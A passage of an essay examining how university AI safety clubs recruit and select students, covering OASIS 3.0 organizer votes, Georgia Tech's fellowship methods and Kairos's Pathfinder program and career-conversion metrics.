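The marketer proposed starting with a technical training course. During the course, organizers could easily gauge how much students cared about existential risk and consider that when choosing people for research. The marketer added that talking about AI risk a lot at socials and inviting safety researchers to dinner "might do most of the work".

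That brings back the worst part of the old model. In a discussion group, a student at least hears the argument where people expect her to question it. Here, she would pick up the belief over dinner while the people deciding whether she gets a research project watched how much she seemed to care. If she wanted the project, she would have an obvious reason to sound worried. Oxford's concern is legitimate, since a safety club shouldn't spend its money training people for work it considers dangerous. A better test would ask applicants what they plan to do with the skills and accept "safety research, though I'm not sure about extinction" as a good answer.

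Clubs have also found projects hard to run. At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh tried two short project sessions for students in the introductory program. Nobody did a project in the first, and two people came to the second. Georgia Tech's club set up accountability groups for students working through ARENA, a demanding course in the engineering side of alignment research. Only two of the roughly 40 participants still work with the club, which has replaced the accountability groups with self-contained workshops of two or three hours. ML @ Berkeley can ask members for 15 hours a week because it turns away 93 percent of applicants, and few new clubs have that many applicants.

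### Recruiting instead of community building

In 2022, when many EA organizers were considering turning their groups toward AI safety, a writer on the EA Forum argued that this was the wrong use of their time. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research had drawn about 100 applicants per opening. The writer concluded that fewer than 1 percent of an AI safety club's members would get jobs in the field, and that it's hard to sustain a community around work that almost nobody in it can do. The writer suggested that organizers consider leaving their clubs to build a recruiting pipeline that prepared people specifically for those jobs. Students could take the online AGISF course and then attend workshops shared by several universities, which would take much less of the organizers' time.

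The 1 percent doesn't quite follow from the hiring figures, because people apply for more than one job. Someone with a 1 percent chance at each of ten openings has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one, if the chances are independent. In practice they are linked, since an unqualified applicant will probably fail at all ten, but a well-prepared one will do much better than 1 percent. An organizer from Georgia Tech noted that the job postings listed few firm requirements, so many of the applicants were bound to be unqualified. The organizer also noted that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Georgia Tech's EA group had more than 35 people taking AGISF that term and was considering starting a separate AI safety club. The organizer didn't want an EA club to give members the impression that they should all be looking for AI safety jobs.

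Recruiting is at least more candid. Students know what a recruiter wants and don't mistake the recruiter's interest for friendship. A recruiter can also admit that most applicants won't get in, which a club eager to keep its members may be slower to mention.

But recruiting makes Hawking's filter worse. If a club exists only to fill jobs, the time it spends on everyone else is wasted, which was the writer's complaint about clubs. A recruiter has no reason to produce the thoughtful civil servants Hawking didn't want to overlook. The students who don't get jobs also matter for their own sake. If 100 students spend a term in a good discussion group and one gets hired, the other 99 have still learned something, whereas in a pure recruiting pipeline they would mainly have learned that they weren't selected.

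### What the organizers agreed on

At OASIS 3.0, an August 2024 workshop for people who run AI safety groups, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them. The project had begun with a meeting in June, and organizers from 13 groups contributed to it. Several groups first wrote up their experiences separately, because the project's organizers wanted to stop everyone from copying the same few opinions. The retreat where Banerjee was convinced could have used a similar precaution.

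Some organizers' votes evidently counted as halves:

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students should do the readings in the session | 9 | 2 |
| Groups should be selective for introductory fellowships, taking under half of applicants, say | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including about doom | 3.5 | 8 |
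| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory fellowships should include hands-on work | 2.5 | 7 |
| It's fine to share socials with the campus EA club | 3.5 | 9 |
| Groups should try to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 |

The organizers mostly rejected the career club for beginners. They preferred reading to coding in a first program, and they didn't want to put talent ahead of motivation. They voted on the example of a highly motivated student with no computer science background who applies to a technical fellowship, so the vote doesn't mean they thought talent unimportant. Everyone wanted to discuss the claim about talent and motivation. They all agreed that groups should be selective about membership, hold members-only events and remove inactive members. A student who thinks slowly,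 or who comes now and then to argue, would have trouble staying in such a club.

In the two votes on advertising, nearly everyone wanted to tell students that the club was about catastrophic risk, but most opposed being as truthful as possible if that included gloom. The second claim combined truthfulness with gloom, so some of the eight who opposed it may only have objected to frightening people at a club fair. An organizer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but tells newcomers that there are "risks from advanced AI" hasn't lied. But Hawking's test applies here too, because a student who later learned what the organizer believed might wonder why nobody had told her.

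One new group, at the University of Buenos Aires, described playing down catastrophe at first. It presented its program as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society and left the heavier topics to the course materials, so participants realized gradually what the subject was. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found that AI safety was much bigger than she had expected. She kept attending, so it probably didn't bother her. EA fellowships also start with what people already accept and move to what they don't, so even an AI safety club may not state its conclusion at the start.

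The votes on working with outsiders were more encouraging. Stanford's 2022 plan was to avoid approaching professors who might be unsympathetic. By 2024, most organizers at OASIS thought groups needed more contact with faculty, and almost all favored working with AI ethics clubs, where students are likely to hear that present harms deserve more attention. But organizers advised against collaborations that would dilute a group's focus, such as joint introductory programs, where beginners would benefit most from hearing the disagreement.

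Lucy and Josh drew a similar lesson from their struggle with members who wanted to talk about present-day risks. They advise founders who care most about catastrophe to start small, make that focus part of the group's culture, and only then expand. A club needs a subject, and its founders are entitled to choose it. But this approach is close to the engagement growth model, in which a group brings in newcomers a few at a time, among people who already agree.

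### Two years at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's group has published more about its methods than most. In 2024–25 it received over 160 applications to its introductory fellowship and ran 16 sections. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the fellowship, but that fewer than 20 percent of fellows became engaged, a pattern they called "high recall and low precision".

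The first of these numbers is weaker evidence of the fellowship's effect than it seems. If the fellowship is the usual way into the club, most active members will have taken it whether or not it influenced them.

Yixiong and Parv openly used the old vocabulary. They wanted to "funnel" first-year students into the fellowship, because many haven't decided what to do with their lives and any who are convinced can help organize for several years. They valued graduate students for being more qualified, less flaky and willing to apply for "whatever jobs you shove in front of them!" They said a strong brand would improve every KPI (key performance indicator), from the number of applicants to the number of people working in AI safety. The tone is jokey, so nobody should read too much into the wording. But being undecided at 18 is also a reason to give someone more time, and the same objection applied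 when CEA gave students' age as a reason to reach them.

The club accepted an older group the next year. In 2025–26 it took about 169 people across both terms and both the technical and policy tracks. Only 70 were undergraduates, and the rest were master's students, PhD students and non-students. That should reduce the worry about impressionable teenagers. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, which collects advice from the next OASIS workshop, recommends the same shift toward graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an impact within two or three years.

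The organizers think one-to-one conversations are probably the most underused tool a club has. The club's leaders have about four a week with new people, or around 120 over a 30-week academic year. The organizers believe people need frequent contact to consider switching careers, and that blogs and speakers aren't enough to convince them they should. In a one-to-one, an organizer can find out how someone sees AI safety and tailor advice to them.

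These conversations could be the best part of the program for a doubter, who can raise an objection in private without holding up a discussion. They could also be where an organizer tries to win over someone who is nearly persuaded. The club's three success stories don't show which is more common, because they describe how people met the organizers but not what those people believed beforehand or whether they changed their minds. In one, an organizer had dinner with Parv and brought him into the organizing team over the following week. Parv is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

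Khire and colleagues advise investing heavily in promising people. They report that almost everyone in the club who completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, showed interest early. Early interest may be a real sign of promise, but investing heavily in the people who show it would produce the same pattern. If organizers give early enthusiasts the referrals, research projects and workshop places, those students will get most of the jobs, even if students who become interested later are just as able. The organizers partly recognize this when they write that raising people's ambitions is often "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

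Their criteria for spotting potential are better than keenness alone, though. They look for impressive work in a person's own field, clear thinking, awareness of uncertainty, and the ability to revise plans when the evidence changes. Alice would score well on these if she stayed long enough for somebody to notice. Half of the technical fellows left before the end, compared with about 15 percent of the policy fellows.

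### What groups have to report

Kairos's program for organizers, the Pathfinder Fellowship, gives groups money, a mentor and ready-made resources. Kairos says the program began with mentoring, in which an experienced organizer helped organizers write a plan for the semester. Mentors now hold three weekly calls with a new organizer, then talk every month or two. They also check in with Kairos about once a month, according to Kairos's *Apply as a Mentor*.

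None of this includes a quota. Experienced organizers who want only funding fill out Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, where they describe their goals for the semester, planned activities, weekly hours and budget. The form has no question about how many members have changed careers. Organizers can also refuse to let Kairos share their data, which Kairos says won't affect their application. This is an improvement on telling each Campus Specialist to produce eight HEAs a year. Kairos has also dealt with part of the complaint about pay by offering stipends only to graduate students.

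Organizers still know that the Pathfinder Fellowship aims to prepare them and their members for careers in AI safety. Fellows need a strong interest in the field and enough knowledge to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. They don't have to show that they can explain the main objections, which CEA's interviewers did try to test. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) explains that applicants also recorded themselves answering two short questions. Kairos could easily use one of them to ask for the best argument against the applicant's view.

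Without a required metric, groups choose their own. Lucy and Josh recount that the British Columbia founders aimed to have at least four people working on AI safety within two years because of the group, and at least 15 taking the idea more seriously. They know of about seven former participants now working in the field, though they don't claim credit for all of them. AIS Collab Germany, which runs discussion groups for students and professionals, reported that around half its participants stayed engaged and about a quarter planned a long-term career in AI safety. These are modest, reasonable things to measure, but in both programs a student who thinks hard and becomes less worried about AI is either counted as a failure or left out.

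Kairos (2026) used an AI agent to search for what its past participants were doing, then checked the results by hand. It found around 80 "career conversions", meaning people in full-time roles at organizations it considers central to AI safety. Kairos believes that its programs caused a large fraction of these, partly because of surveys before and after the programs and partly because many of these people had dealt only with Kairos on their way into the field. This evidence supports its claim, but someone who dealt only with Kairos might have found another program if Kairos hadn't existed.

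The conversions are also getting faster. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and notes that more people are making risky moves such as dropping out of university. The urgency may be justified given how quickly AI is advancing, but it leaves students much less time to find out whether they agree, and a degree is hard to resume after a change of mind. Kairos also considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full-time. Levin used to say nearly the same about retreats.

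Kairos is expanding with $50 million it has raised from Coefficient Giving. It funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students who could start new groups and tries to persuade them to, because only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group. The initiative describes the strongest existing groups as "talent pipelines" and offers to take on some of the organizing work at first. This help could protect a new club from its leader's inexperience, but the recruiting could also mean that the person students go to with their doubts is someone who had never considered starting a club until a stranger talked them into it.

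Record-keeping has changed the most. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have taken part in programs or applied for jobs, which it hopes employers across the field will use to find candidates. People will be able to see their full profile, add to it, or leave the database at any time. These controls are better than anything the commenters on Hawking's post proposed for club records. But an entry in a shared database could affect which employers contact a student, whereas an organizer's private opinion of her once affected only whether she was invited to dinner.

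One reader of the announcement worried that training more safety researchers might only help AI companies move faster. The reader wanted a robust program to encourage people to leave if they decided their work was making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of this. A student group organizer replied that Kairos helps people judge the effects of their work, including whether to take safety jobs at AI companies. A student who used that help and decided against the field would have used the program well, but would not be counted among the 80.
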